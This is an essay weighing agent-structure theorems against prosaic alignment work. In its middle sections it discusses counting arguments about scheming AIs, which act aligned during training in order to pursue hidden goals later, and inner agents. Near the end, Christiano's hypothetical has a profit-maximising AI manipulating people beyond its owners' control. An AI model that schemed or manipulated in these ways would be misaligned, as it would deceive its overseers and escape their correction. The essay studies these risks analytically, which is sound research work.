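# Is proving agent-structure theorems a worthwhile use of alignment research effort?

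## What an agent-structure theorem would say

An agent-structure theorem would derive facts about a system's internal structure from its agent-like behaviour. The premise would be that the system reliably steers its surroundings toward a narrow set of outcomes, which an observer can see from outside. The conclusion would be that the system contains a model of the world, a process that searches for plans, and perhaps a stored representation of a goal. Nobody has yet proved such a theorem in the form its proponents want, and they have not settled what it should state. *Agent-Structure Problem*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that has hosted much of the discussion, describes the open question as whether systems that behave like agents necessarily have an internal structure that makes them agentic.

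AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Work on agent-structure theorems is part of a branch of alignment called agent foundations, where researchers look for a mathematical theory of agents and minds in general that doesn't depend on how an AI is built. Researchers in prosaic alignment instead assume that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's, and they study those methods, often by experimenting on existing models. Researchers disagree about whether proving agent-structure theorems deserves effort that could go into prosaic work, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the theorems are supposed to establish.

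### Behaviour and structure

A thermostat holds a room near 20 degrees. It turns the heating on when someone opens a window and off when a crowd warms the room. This behaviour is modestly agent-like, because the thermostat pushes the room into a small set of states and corrects for disturbances. Inside, it has a temperature sensor and a switch, but no model of the house or the weather and no way of comparing plans.

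Alex Altair, who leads a small agent foundations group called Dovetail, gives another example, a maze-solver that only follows the left-hand wall. This rule always works in mazes without loops, so the maze-solver would score perfectly on a test of a thousand such mazes, even though it keeps no map and plans no route. If the maze contains a free-standing block of wall, however, it may circle the block forever. Altair calls the maze-solver a policy, meaning anything that maps a system's observations to its actions, whether or not it is an agent.

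The standard example of behaviour without interesting structure is the lookup table, a policy that stores an action for every possible history of observations. Such a table can reproduce any capable policy's behaviour exactly, by listing what that policy does after each history it could encounter. Running the table only involves finding the right row and reading off the action, yet someone watching from outside couldn't distinguish it from the original, even if the original was a brilliant planner.

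Behaviour is the mapping from observations to actions, and structure is how the system gets from one to the other. Dovetail's reference page *Behavior versus structure* illustrates the distinction with sorting algorithms. Bubble sort swaps neighbouring items until no pair is out of order, while quicksort splits the list around a chosen item and then sorts the two parts. Both return the same sorted list, so a record of their inputs and outputs would not show that, on a thousand items, bubble sort may need 499,500 comparisons while quicksort needs about eleven thousand on average.

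The difference matters for safety because testers see only a sample of the inputs. Dovetail points out that agent-like behaviour on that sample does not guarantee agent-like behaviour elsewhere, whereas agent-like structure does carry over. A table with rows for ten thousand test situations has no useful entry for the next one. A planner can use its world model to find a plan there too, and if its designers would reject its goal, it now pursues that goal competently in a situation nobody tested. Dovetail's wording is a little too strong, since a planner is competent only in situations its world model covers (a chess engine, for example, can plan only in chess). Still, two systems with identical test results can behave very differently after deployment because their structures differ.

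### From Garrabrant's question to Kwa's bounty

In August 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked on LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He said the question was not well specified, because he did not know what either phrase should mean. He suggested that the real question might be whether anyone could define the fuzzy terms so that the implication came out true, useful and in the spirit of the original. He wrote, "I mostly think the answer is no", but he thought that a positive answer would be very useful and that looking for one might help people work out what the terms ought to mean.

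An agent-structure theorem would be true by definition, and empty, if agent-like behaviour were defined as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce. Garrabrant wanted two descriptions of the same class of architectures, one based on what they do and the other on how they are written. This looks uncomfortably close to what Rice's theorem rules out, which is a general procedure for deciding from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Garrabrant thought that a probabilistic statement that also covered the program's whole causal history might have a chance of avoiding this obstacle.

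Causal history is also why Garrabrant did not accept the lookup table as a direct counterexample. Something has to fill in the table, and perhaps the only way to find good entries is an agent-like search. His longer version of the conjecture therefore lets the architecture be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to your attention. One commenter raised the Sphex wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus. The wasp might be an agent, or it might be part of a larger agent whose search took place among the wasp's ancestors. Garrabrant was inclined to define architecture broadly enough to include evolution. That makes the conjecture easier to believe but less useful for inspecting an AI system, because an inspector who knows only that there is a planner in the system or somewhere in its past can't tell whether the system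 itself plans.

John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) treats the question as part of a wider programme. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent a selection process, such as natural selection, machine-learning training or a competitive market, will favour in a broad class of environments. Wentworth describes a kind of agent by its "type signature", a term borrowed from programming that here covers the agent's main components (including whether its goal is a utility function), what passes between those components and the environment, and how the abstract description relates to the physical system that implements it. His list of type-signature questions includes whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internals. He also suggests facts that might lead to new theorems. For example, animals that stay in one place do not usually develop brains, and one could ask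 whether something similar is true of agents in general.

Wentworth counts several older results as selection theorems, including the coherence theorems of decision theory. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. The coherence theorems show that any undominated strategy is equivalent to maximising expected utility for some assignment of probabilities and utilities. They are not about selection, but one would expect a selection process to replace dominated strategies with the ones that beat them. They also do not show how an agent works internally. For example, a trader whose bets are all coherent may be computing expected utilities or copying a colleague who does.

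Wentworth was also writing a series of posts that he meant to end in a theorem about internals. In 2022 Thomas Kwa stated the theorem the series was aiming at and offered a $5,000 prize for it. According to Kwa's statement, a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a relatively small portion of their possible states very likely has an internal world model and search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as the model's size, or the optimisation behind it, increases. To win, an entrant had to make the statement precise and prove it in full before Wentworth did, or disprove it and prove a well-motivated weaker claim. Partial contributions would earn a proportional share. The prize was to shrink to zero over about twelve months, so it would have run out around the middle of 2023. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* credits the bounty to Wentworth, though Wentworth's own account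 names Kwa. Neither mentions a winner.

Wentworth (2022) gives that account in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, which he wrote so that he could in principle judge entries for prizes of this kind. Most of it concerns ways of solving the wrong problem. He requires the search process to accept a goal from a fairly broad range and return a plan that achieves it, though it need not use brute-force search, which lists and evaluates every action. The search process must also be separable from the rest of the system, so that only the goal, the plan and random noise pass between them. Such a boundary is called a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes everything on one side statistically independent of everything on the other. The world model needs its own boundary. It takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, although Wentworth calls the exact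 form of those queries "a wide-open question".

Proofs of behavioural equivalence earn no credit under these rules, so the coherence theorems do not qualify. An entry must also use a framework rich enough to describe the everyday world, so it may not assume that the system can observe everything relevant about its environment. Wentworth requires a disproof to cover every framework that plausibly applies to the real world, whereas a proof need only use one. An appeal to Rice's theorem fails as a disproof because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs. This asymmetry is defensible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because a critic who finds a counterexample will probably be told that the statement lacked a condition.

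Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's post, pointed out a missing condition almost immediately. He asked why anyone should expect the claim to be true, and reasoned that the system would have to hold its target against powerful opposition. His example was a thermostat that could keep a room at its set temperature even while a hostile human civilisation tried to cool it. An ordinary thermostat would fail, and any system that succeeded would have to anticipate attacks it had never met. Ruthenis proposed adding the word "robustly" to the premise. Wentworth replied that he had meant to include robustness all along and amended the post. The condition helps with several of the counterexamples that Alex Flint listed in the same discussion. For instance, a virus steers a whole population toward coughing, but only until immune systems or vaccines stop it. Evolution is a harder case because it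 does adapt, and Flint and the researcher Adam Jermyn agreed that one could credit it with a world model and a planning process only with caveats.

Flint also described a program that poses a problem for requiring separable parts. The program starts with a plan, draws several candidate world models, and scores how well each one models the world. It then adjusts the plan slightly in the direction each candidate favours, giving more weight to those with better scores, and repeats the process. Flint argued that this should converge on the same plan as an agent that first assigns a probability to every possible world model and then plans using all of them, weighted by probability, though in general it needs more computation. The program never stores such a set of probabilities, or even a single best model. It still does modelling when it draws and scores candidates, but it has no lasting component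 that an inspector could label "world model". If Flint is right, good performance alone cannot imply separable parts, and a theorem would need a further premise about efficiency. Flint thought it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version of his program must separate modelling from planning.

### Altair's set-up

In April 2024, Altair published what he called a loose formalism, an attempt to describe how good performance could force a policy toward agent structure. It followed a few months of part-time work with a team of six at the research programme AI Safety Camp. In his working picture, agent structure has three parts: a world model that starts out ignorant and updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of the agent's values for choosing among those results.

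It begins with two coupled machines, an environment with state $s$ and a policy with memory $m$. At each tick of the clock the environment emits an observation, which is 0 or 1. The policy updates its memory and emits an action, also 0 or 1, and the environment then moves to its next state. In symbols,

$$s_{\text{next}} = \Phi_{\text{env}}\big(s,\ \text{act}(\Phi_{\pi}(m,\ \text{obs}(s)))\big),$$

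where $\Phi_{\text{env}}$ and $\Phi_{\pi}$ are the rules by which the environment and the policy update, and obs and act extract the observation and the action. The clean split between the two machines is a simplification. A real agent is a part of the world it acts on, and Altair leaves that complication, known as embedded agency, for later work.

The policy has to face a whole class of environments, which might stand for the varied training data of a machine-learning model or even for different laws of physics. The class must be diverse, because the wall-follower would get a perfect score if the class held only mazes without loops. The class of policies must also be broad enough to contain lookup tables, ideal planners and everything between them. Altair runs every policy in every environment and combines the results into one number, $\text{perf}(\pi, t)$, the overall performance of policy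 $\pi$ up to time $t$. He leaves the measure open but takes expected utility as the natural choice, which means scoring each state of the environment and averaging over the environments with some weighting. Scoring policies this way does not assume that they are maximising utility.

Next comes the filter. Discard every policy whose performance falls below some threshold $r$, and ask what the survivors have in common. At this stage they need not have anything in common, because for each good policy the class may also contain the table that copies it. Altair therefore adds a cap $n$ on description length, the number of bits it takes to write the policy down. The surviving set is

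$$\text{POL}(t, r, n) = \{\pi \mid \text{perf}(\pi, t) \ge r,\ \text{len}(\pi) \le n\}.$$

The cap works because tables grow exponentially. After one step the history is either 0 or 1, so the table needs two rows. The second step adds four rows (for 00, 01, 10 and 11), the third adds eight, and after $t$ steps the table has $2^{t+1} - 2$ rows.

| Steps | Rows in the full table |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
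| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 |

Suppose the behaviour is to repeat back the last observation. A one-line program can do this for any number of steps. A table that does the same passes a billion rows before the thirtieth step, and even at one bit per row it exceeds a cap of one million bits from the nineteenth step onward. If the table's contents follow a pattern, someone can compress it into a shorter program, but Altair observes that the structure of the compression then becomes the structure of the policy.

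In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Alfred Harwood of Altair's team made a version of this argument quantitative. Harwood considers a black box that seems to compute some function. If a tester has tried it on 100 inputs of a billion bits each, and the outputs are as long, a plain lookup table needs at least 200 billion bits, while a program that computes the function stays the same length however many inputs are tried. Giving each entry a short code shrinks the table, but different entries still need different codes. When no entry repeats, $N$ pairs of inputs and outputs need at least $2N \log_2(2N)$ bits. If the box is known to hold a program of 10,000 bits, 502 correct answers are therefore enough to exclude a table. The true number is lower, because the bound leaves out the machinery for searching and decoding. Harwood rightly calls the result a very weak selection theorem, since it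 excludes one structure and leaves every other possibility open, including programs that do some computing and then consult a small table. Harwood did not really dispute one commenter's objection that nearly all real programs are such mixtures, and that which algorithm a program runs matters far more than whether it is a table.

The exponential growth also depends on the environment class. If the class holds a thousand deterministic environments and the policy is also deterministic, each environment produces a single history, and a table that covers all of them for a hundred steps needs at most 100,000 rows. The table needs the full exponential number of rows only when the class is rich enough to make most histories possible. Altair notes that the size of the environment class could be one of the quantities in the theorem.

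He then introduces the object on which everything else depends, a function struct that assigns each policy a degree of agent structure between 0 and 1. An ideal agent scores 1 and a lookup table perhaps 0. He also replaces the threshold $r$ with $\delta$, the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal, because only finitely many action sequences are possible by time $t$ and an ever-rising threshold would eventually leave no survivors. For a similar reason the cap $n$ must be large enough to admit at least one real agent. The theorem he hopes for would supply a function $\epsilon$ such that every surviving policy satisfies

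$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \epsilon(t, \delta, n).$$

Given a machine-learning model's size, how long it ran and how well it did, one could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. If $\epsilon$ were 0.1, every policy that passed the filter would score at least 0.9 for agent structure. A constant $\epsilon$ of 1 would satisfy the inequality without excluding any policy, so Altair also wants $\epsilon$ to approach 0 as the test becomes longer and stricter, for any fixed $n$. (His post lets $\delta$ go to infinity in this limit, but since $\delta$ measures a shortfall, it should presumably go to zero.) He acknowledges that this may fail, because a family of policies with no agent structure may reach perfect performance in the limit.

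Flint's program is a candidate for that family. Its code is short, so a cap on description length does not remove it, and Altair's filter does not penalize the extra computation it needs. Whether it counts against the theorem depends on how struct would score a policy whose modelling and planning are tangled together, and Altair does not define struct. He writes that the statement is not yet even a conjecture, because a conjecture needs a definite truth value and he has given most of his objects only "type signatures", which specify the kinds of input each takes and output each gives.

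He lists other forms the theorem might take. One would show only that policies which do better than average have some agent structure. A much stronger one would show that the agent-structured policy is the only optimal one. A third would show that policies which perform well contain a model of their particular environment. There has since been progress on this third form. For example, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives world models and belief-like memory from low average regret (regret is how far a policy's performance falls short of the best possible). A world model is only one of the parts that Altair and Wentworth wanted to find.

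Some alignment researchers think theorems of this kind are worth proving because they would show what to look for inside a dangerous AI system. Others would put the same effort into experiments on existing systems. A third group agrees that the theory is needed but doubts anyone can finish it in time.

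## The case for trying to prove such theorems

Advocates argue that an agent-structure theorem would improve some other method, such as inspecting a trained network or learning what people value. None claims that the theorem would make an AI system safe by itself. The theorem's value therefore depends on how well the other method would work with that help.

### A target for interpretability

Training selects a system for its outputs, and the selected system may contain an agent with a goal of its own, which alignment researchers call an inner agent. In a 2021 discussion of *Selection Theorems* with readers, Wentworth said the main obstacle to dealing with inner agents was that "we don't even understand what kind-of-thing we're supposed to look for". Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to identify the computations that parts of a trained network carry out, and they mostly work upward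 from small parts. Altair sees the agent structure problem as an attempt to work from the other direction, starting with what the whole system achieves.

In episode 15 of AXRP (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth illustrated the gap with the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by tracking its concentration while swimming. The bacterium keeps going while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A molecule on the cell's surface gains phosphate groups when it meets sugar and loses them at a steady rate, so the number attached indicates whether conditions are getting better or worse. Biologists describe the bacterium as modelling its surroundings and pursuing food, but their detailed models are systems of equations with a few feedback loops, and biologists have no procedure for getting from the equations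 to a goal or a world model. Wentworth thinks we are in the same position with neural networks.

Suppose someone proved that any network which performs well enough on some class of tasks contains a search process with the boundary Wentworth describes, where a goal goes in, a plan comes out and nothing else passes but noise. An inspector could then take a group $G$ of the network's units and check whether

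$$I(X_G;\ X_{\text{rest}} \mid \text{goal},\ \text{plan}) \approx 0,$$

where $I$ measures how much the activity of the group reveals about the activity of the rest once the goal and the plan are known. A network of only 1,000 units has about $10^{301}$ possible groups, so nobody could check them all, but a search algorithm would at least have something to minimise. The theorem would also change what a failed search means. Today an inspector who finds no planner can't tell whether the network lacks one or the tools missed it. If the network met the theorem's premise, the tools must have missed it.

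A proof that something exists need not help anyone find it. The intermediate value theorem guarantees that a continuous function which starts below zero and ends above it crosses zero somewhere, but not where. Its proof by bisection is more useful because repeatedly halving the interval closes in on the crossing. A useful agent-structure theorem would need a constructive part like that, and neither Kwa's statement nor Altair's requires one. In Altair's version, an inspector could know that a network scores at least 0.9 for agent structure without knowing where any of the parts are. But in *Defining agents*, Dovetail aims for a formal criterion for both whether a system contains an agent and where the agent is, reasoning that detecting one would probably involve finding its world model and values.

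Once engineers had found the AI's goal, they could try what Wentworth calls retargeting the search. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes this as finding the components that work like a utility function and replacing calls to them with calls to the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has. The planner would then score plans by the user's values, with no loss of competence. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) still has this as the last step, after clearing up the confusions about agency and abstraction, doing interpretability that generalises, and looking through the AI's concepts for a good target.

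Retargeting works only if the system's behaviour follows the component that the engineers replace. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope imagine a case where it wouldn't. A hospital system asks a language model for $N$ surgical plans, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. An inspector would find a search over plans and an explicit objective. Belrose and Pope expect that as $N$ grows, the system will find plans that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They do not expect it to start blackmailing administrators to prevent lawsuits. The example doesn't contradict Kwa's statement, because a system whose classifier can be fooled is not robustly steering anything, but it does show that finding a scoring component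 inside a search is weaker evidence about what a system will do than the word "goal" suggests.

Retargeting also requires a replacement goal. A reader of Wentworth's 2025 update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, so an AI with a different architecture might have no ready-made concept of what people value. Even an engineer with full access to the planner would then have no such concept to set as its new goal.

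### What learning human values would need

In a 2021 post, Wentworth claimed that good enough selection theorems would take researchers most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment. Rohin Shah, reviewing the post for his Alignment Newsletter, asked how. He could imagine a theorem showing that training produces aligned systems by default, but if training doesn't, he did not see how the theorem would quickly lead to a solution. Wentworth replied that he expected the biggest contribution to be an account of what kind of thing human values are. He reminded Shah that Shah had concluded in his own series that learning values from behaviour requires more assumptions.

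Behaviour alone does not determine values. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and succeed. We can write a person's behaviour as $\pi = P(R)$, where $R$ is what they value and $P$ is how they turn values into actions. If $P$ picks the action that scores highest on $R$, then a planner that picks the lowest-scoring action behaves identically when its values are $-R$, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two.

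Wentworth hoped that theorems about what natural selection favours could supply the missing assumptions. A theorem only about behaviour would not help with the chess player, since natural selection acts the same way on two people who behave identically. The theorem would have to be about internal structure, such as one showing that an efficient brain represents what it seeks rather than what it avoids seeking. Wentworth seems to have had something like this in mind, since he told Shah that he did not imagine limiting value learning to behavioural data, and that he expected theorems about how agents are embodied to make the brain's structure usable as evidence.

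Wentworth also thinks the standard assumptions are wrong, and he uses a financial market as an example. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and after some trading they hold 150 of each. The price at which they'll trade next depends on who got richer along the way. The two stocks might trade one for one after one history and two for one after another. An ideal market of this sort has no utility function, even though nobody can extract free money from it. The coherence theorems don't give it one because they implicitly assume that preferences don't depend on the path taken. Like the market, people have internal states, so a learner that fits a single utility function to a person may be fitting the wrong kind of object. Wentworth cites a variant for agents with internal state, in which the agent has several utility functions and settles for outcomes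 where none can rise without another falling.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, doubted that theorems were the way to choose a model of human preferences. He expected engineers to choose one based on what they need to do with it, such as compare how two models rate the same future. Wentworth replied that the system may not fit the model they want. His example was a prediction with two peaks, which no single best estimate can summarise. If a parcel will arrive at either nine or five, "one o'clock, give or take four hours" is a poor answer, even if the customer wants a single time.

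That reply is convincing about the form of human values, but it doesn't address their content. A theorem might show that people's values are several utility functions over concepts in their world models, but researchers would still have to learn which functions and which concepts, and then get an AI to act on them. Wentworth identified an obstacle that a theorem could remove, which is less than he had claimed. Shah found the exchange helpful and rewrote his summary around it. He judged the programme more useful than other alignment research he had seen proposed, though he was more excited about studying particular development paths. He did not expect the programme to yield a theorem that derives catastrophe from intelligence alone.

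### Counting possible models

Wentworth also told Shah that selection theorems could show under which pressures inner agents arise and what goals they are likely to have. For now, people who worry about inner agents often argue by counting. Their main concern is a scheming AI, which behaves well in training because doing so will help it pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* gives what has become the standard version of the argument. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all of them give it a reason to earn high reward for the time being. There are therefore more ways to be a schemer, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one.

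Whether other things are equal decides the matter. If $H$ is the set of possible models that earn high reward, $S$ is the schemers among them, and $w(m)$ is how likely training is to produce model $m$, then

$$P(\text{schemer} \mid \text{high reward}) = \frac{\sum_{m \in S} w(m)}{\sum_{m \in H} w(m)}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 schemers and ten other models. If all are equally likely, the probability of a schemer is 99%. If scheming takes extra machinery that makes each schemer 1,024 times less likely than each of the others, the probability falls to about 9%, even though the counts haven't changed.

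Belrose and Pope challenge the equal weights by applying the same counting argument to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power 99,999,008 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of them give wrong answers on new problems. The counting argument therefore implies that the network should have memorised its examples and failed on everything else, yet networks trained this way do learn to add. This can't be explained by saying that bad networks are impossible to build, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to such networks and ended at one with 98.5% accuracy on new data.

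Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every outcome equal probability when there's no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, if the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50% chance. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

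Carlsmith had already warned against applying indifference without considering how training chooses among models. He relies more on a vaguer version of the argument, that because there are "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that people once had the same vague worry about memorisation, and that experiments have since refuted it.

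Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments himself, replied that the parody should count programs rather than functions. If a rule takes $k$ bits to write down and the program has room for $n$ bits, the remaining $n-k$ bits can be anything, so $2^{n-k}$ programs implement the rule. A 30-bit rule for addition would have $2^{470}$ times as many programs as a 500-bit list of memorised answers. Simple rules therefore dominate the count, which correctly predicts that networks generalise. Belrose objected that this builds in a preference for short programs, and that reasoning about idealised computers may not carry over to neural networks. Hubinger answered that the preference follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1.

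Steven Byrnes later extended Hubinger's point to goals. The simplest specification might be a program that leaves its goal blank and pursues whatever random bits fill that slot, and nearly all such goals would be bad. But he granted that this matters only for systems already capable of scheming. In one experiment, an agent trained on video game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Byrnes attributes this to the agent being too simple to fake an interest in coins.

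Both sides have now given up the unweighted count, and they disagree about $w$. Belrose and Pope have shown that an unweighted count is worthless, but their 0.1% also depends on how training weights schemers. They argue for that part only briefly, citing considerations such as a bias toward functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do. Hubinger's weights are better defined, but they come from an idealised computer and don't account for how training gets from one network to another. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update estimated that the time needed to find a solution with 1,000 parts grows exponentially in 1,000 if the parts are useless until all are in place, but that the exponent is closer to 50 if training can assemble the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts. Training might therefore find only one of two models in practice, even if both are equally common among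 possible networks.

Altair hopes that work on the agent structure problem will turn informal counting arguments into formal ones. His proposed theorem would instead put a lower bound on the agent structure of *every* policy that passes the filter for performance and length. Because the bound would hold for every such policy, it wouldn't depend on how training chooses among them, so it would need neither $w$ nor the principle of indifference. (Kwa's version, where the conclusion is only very likely, does need a weighting.) But Altair's theorem wouldn't identify the agent's goal, so a schemer and an honest planner with the same machinery would get the same score for agent structure.

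Such a theorem would still bear on the argument, because Carlsmith's reasoning starts with models that already pursue goals. Belrose and Pope doubt that models have such goals to count. They think that talking about goals is a way of classifying behaviour, and that trained networks have a collection of habits triggered by context. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a planner able to accept any goal is inefficient, since it must keep information its present task doesn't use. Belrose has since called this part of the essay a fallback for readers who still accept some form of the principle of indifference. Those readers could no longer rely on it if someone proved that capable systems must represent a goal separately from their planning.

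### Shannon's axioms as a precedent

Altair has another hope for the theorem, which is that it would give researchers a reason to adopt one definition of an agent. He compares it to Claude Shannon's derivation of his measure of information. In 1948 Shannon asked for a function $H$ of a list of probabilities that would measure how uncertain the outcome is. He required that $H$ vary continuously with the probabilities, that it grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and that breaking one choice into successive choices leave the total unchanged. (Altair speaks of four axioms, but Shannon's paper lists these three.) The only functions that qualify are

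$$H = -K \sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $K$ just sets the unit. With outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, $H$ is about 1.46 bits. One can also flip a fair coin first and then, half the time, make a further choice with odds of two to one. The coin contributes 1 bit and the further choice 0.92 bits half the time, which again comes to 1.46.

Dovetail's *Agent* gives an informal start on a similar derivation. It defines an agent as having five parts: a boundary, channels for input and output, a world model, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the model and values to choose actions. A system that would push the world toward the same outcomes in any of a wide range of environments must be able to affect its environment. Because actions that help in one environment do harm in another, it must also take in information, work out which environment it is in, and act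 accordingly, so it has some kind of model. The derivation does not yet show that the system represents values or chooses by planning. Dovetail also allows the parts to blur together, so even a complete derivation might not give an inspector clear boundaries to look for.

Shannon's result is a uniqueness theorem. Of the forms Altair lists, only the strongest resembles it, because in that form the agent-structured policy is the only optimal one. Weaker forms would show that good policies have agent structure to some degree, and several rival definitions of "agent structure" could all satisfy such a theorem. An elegant derivation can also make a poor definition more popular. The coherence theorems derive expected utility from conditions that many people find intuitive, and they led many researchers to define agents as expected utility maximizers. In a review of *Selection Theorems*, the commenter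 DragonGod pointed out that the theorems assume preferences never change, do not depend on the path taken, and rank every pair of options. People violate these conditions, and so do some systems that nobody can exploit.

Shannon wrote that his axioms lent some plausibility to his definitions, but that the real justification lay in the definitions' implications. The most important implication was that $H$ is the limit on how far anyone can compress messages from a source, which engineers could use without knowing the axioms. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth takes a similar view of concepts. He argues that Newton could tell he had the right notions of force, mass and acceleration because a simple law connected them. He expects the wrong notion of modularity to lead to theorems that assume a lot and prove little. By that standard, a derivation would be a good reason to try a definition of agency,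 but the reason to keep it would be that it later helped someone find a world model in a network where other methods had failed.

### What a disproof would show

Altair writes that he would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. Suppose someone exhibited a family of policies that perform well across a wide range of environments but have no agent structure. A laboratory could then no longer clear a system just because its inspectors had found no planner. Methods that depend on finding and replacing a goal would be known not to work on such policies, and researchers could instead study what these policies have in common.

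Wentworth sets a higher bar for disproof because he is claiming, roughly, that the theorem is true in some realistic formalisation. One example would establish that claim, but a disproof has to cover every realistic formalisation. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* makes the point with machine learning. One can "prove" that learning is impossible by assuming that the function to be learned could be any function at all, since the learner would then need exponentially many examples. Learning works anyway because the world has a great deal of structure. Causes act locally, influences travel at finite speed, and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A disproof has to hold even in formalisations that include this kind of structure. Wentworth's model for such a disproof is Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gödel proved for one system of arithmetic by an argument that carries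 over to any sufficiently expressive system.

A physical counterexample would avoid some of this, since it can't be an artefact of someone's choice of mathematics. But when Alex Flint asked whether one would be enough, Wentworth said only that it could be enough in principle, and that he wouldn't be surprised to conclude that the problem statement had left something out.

Flint then described a case that shows how even an unsuccessful counterexample can be informative. A central computer sends out simple robots to gather some resource. Each day it finds the robots that gathered the most and builds more like them. The system gets steadily better at gathering, but it's hard to say where its world model or its planning might be. Now suppose that, to save time, the engineers train a predictor on the robots' video recordings, so that the computer can estimate how a new robot would do without building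 it. The computer then searches for designs with good predicted results. The predictor is plainly a world model, and the search is plainly planning. Flint suspected that combining the two was only one way of organising information for action, and that natural systems need not use it. Like his earlier program with tangled parts, the case suggests that the theorem is missing a premise about speed or efficiency.

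One argument for this work is that we learn something whether or not the proofs succeed. We would probably discover a series of missing conditions rather than get a final answer. That can be useful, provided we eventually stop finding new conditions.

### The programme since 2021

Reviewers of *Selection Theorems* praised the idea more than any results. Victoria Krakovna, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as Vika, called it one of the most useful directions in the foundations of alignment because it applies directly to systems built with machine learning. DragonGod liked that a theorem could outlast today's methods, and compared the idea to the study of algorithms. A sorting program that works by comparing pairs of items must distinguish all $n!$ possible orders, and each comparison has two outcomes, so in the worst case it needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons. For a thousand items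 that is 8,530 for any such program on any hardware. The analogy is slightly too favorable to agent-structure theorems, because the sorting bound limits what a program can achieve with a given number of comparisons. It applies equally to bubble sort and quicksort, so it can't be used to tell which of them is running. DragonGod also worried that "agent" might be the wrong category, since a language model that has had only its initial training is powerful but doesn't fit the usual picture of an agent.

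Kwa commented about two years after the post appeared, when his bounty had already ended. He still thought the post valuable, mainly for the lesson that any argument from coherence should come down to an argument about selection. But he had not seen much research on selection theorems since, and he knew of no strong practical uses for related work on what kinds of solutions training favours. He wondered whether the field was ready for a problem this difficult.

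Altair's group has continued this work. He and Harwood run a Dovetail research fellowship, and *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow since November 2025. The talk is about extending a proof that general agents contain world models, so that it also covers agents that act partly at random and worlds they cannot fully observe. That is progress on one of the five parts of Dovetail's definition.

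Wentworth has moved further from the original question. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he argues for theory on the grounds that trial-and-error engineering works well mostly in fields where theory has already narrowed down what to try. He now works on a theory of natural abstractions, which are summaries of the world that very different minds should all find useful. In a box of gas, for instance, molecular collisions soon scramble every detail except the energy, the number of particles and the volume, so any observer who wants to predict the gas will end up using those three. He thinks human values are about such summaries rather than about atoms. One reader replied that he was trying to go straight from a few examples to a general theory, and should study particular concepts in detail first. Wentworth describes his search for the next result as wide open. The problems he lists include how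 high-level laws arise from low-level ones and how a network comes to represent the structure of its data, but they do not include proving a theorem about planners.

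## The case for studying present AI systems instead

A researcher who spends three years on an agent-structure theorem could instead spend them studying the AI systems that companies are building now. Someone who thinks the second option would do more to make AI safe can prefer it while still accepting that the theorem is true and useful.

### A path we can already see

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the basic argument in November 2016. He thought people might build what he called prosaic AGI, an artificial general intelligence that replicates human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance at more than 10% and wanted prosaic AGI to be the largest focus of alignment research. He argued that researchers could do meaningful work without waiting to learn more about what powerful AI would look like, because they might already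 know.

His example was an organisation run by a program trained to maximise profit through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program toward whatever behaviour earns more reward. A powerful enough program could outcompete human firms at making widgets, and also at lobbying and manipulation. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its hardware and reward signal. Researchers can recognise this problem and start working on it without a theory of what agents are.

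Christiano also argued that not knowing the details of future AI reduces researchers' productivity less than one might expect. Suppose each possible design would need a completely different approach to alignment, and researchers work on the most likely design, which has probability $p$. Their work then has probability $p$ of being useful. Knowing the design in advance would raise that probability to 1, which would make them at most $1/p$ times as productive, or four times if there were four equally likely designs.

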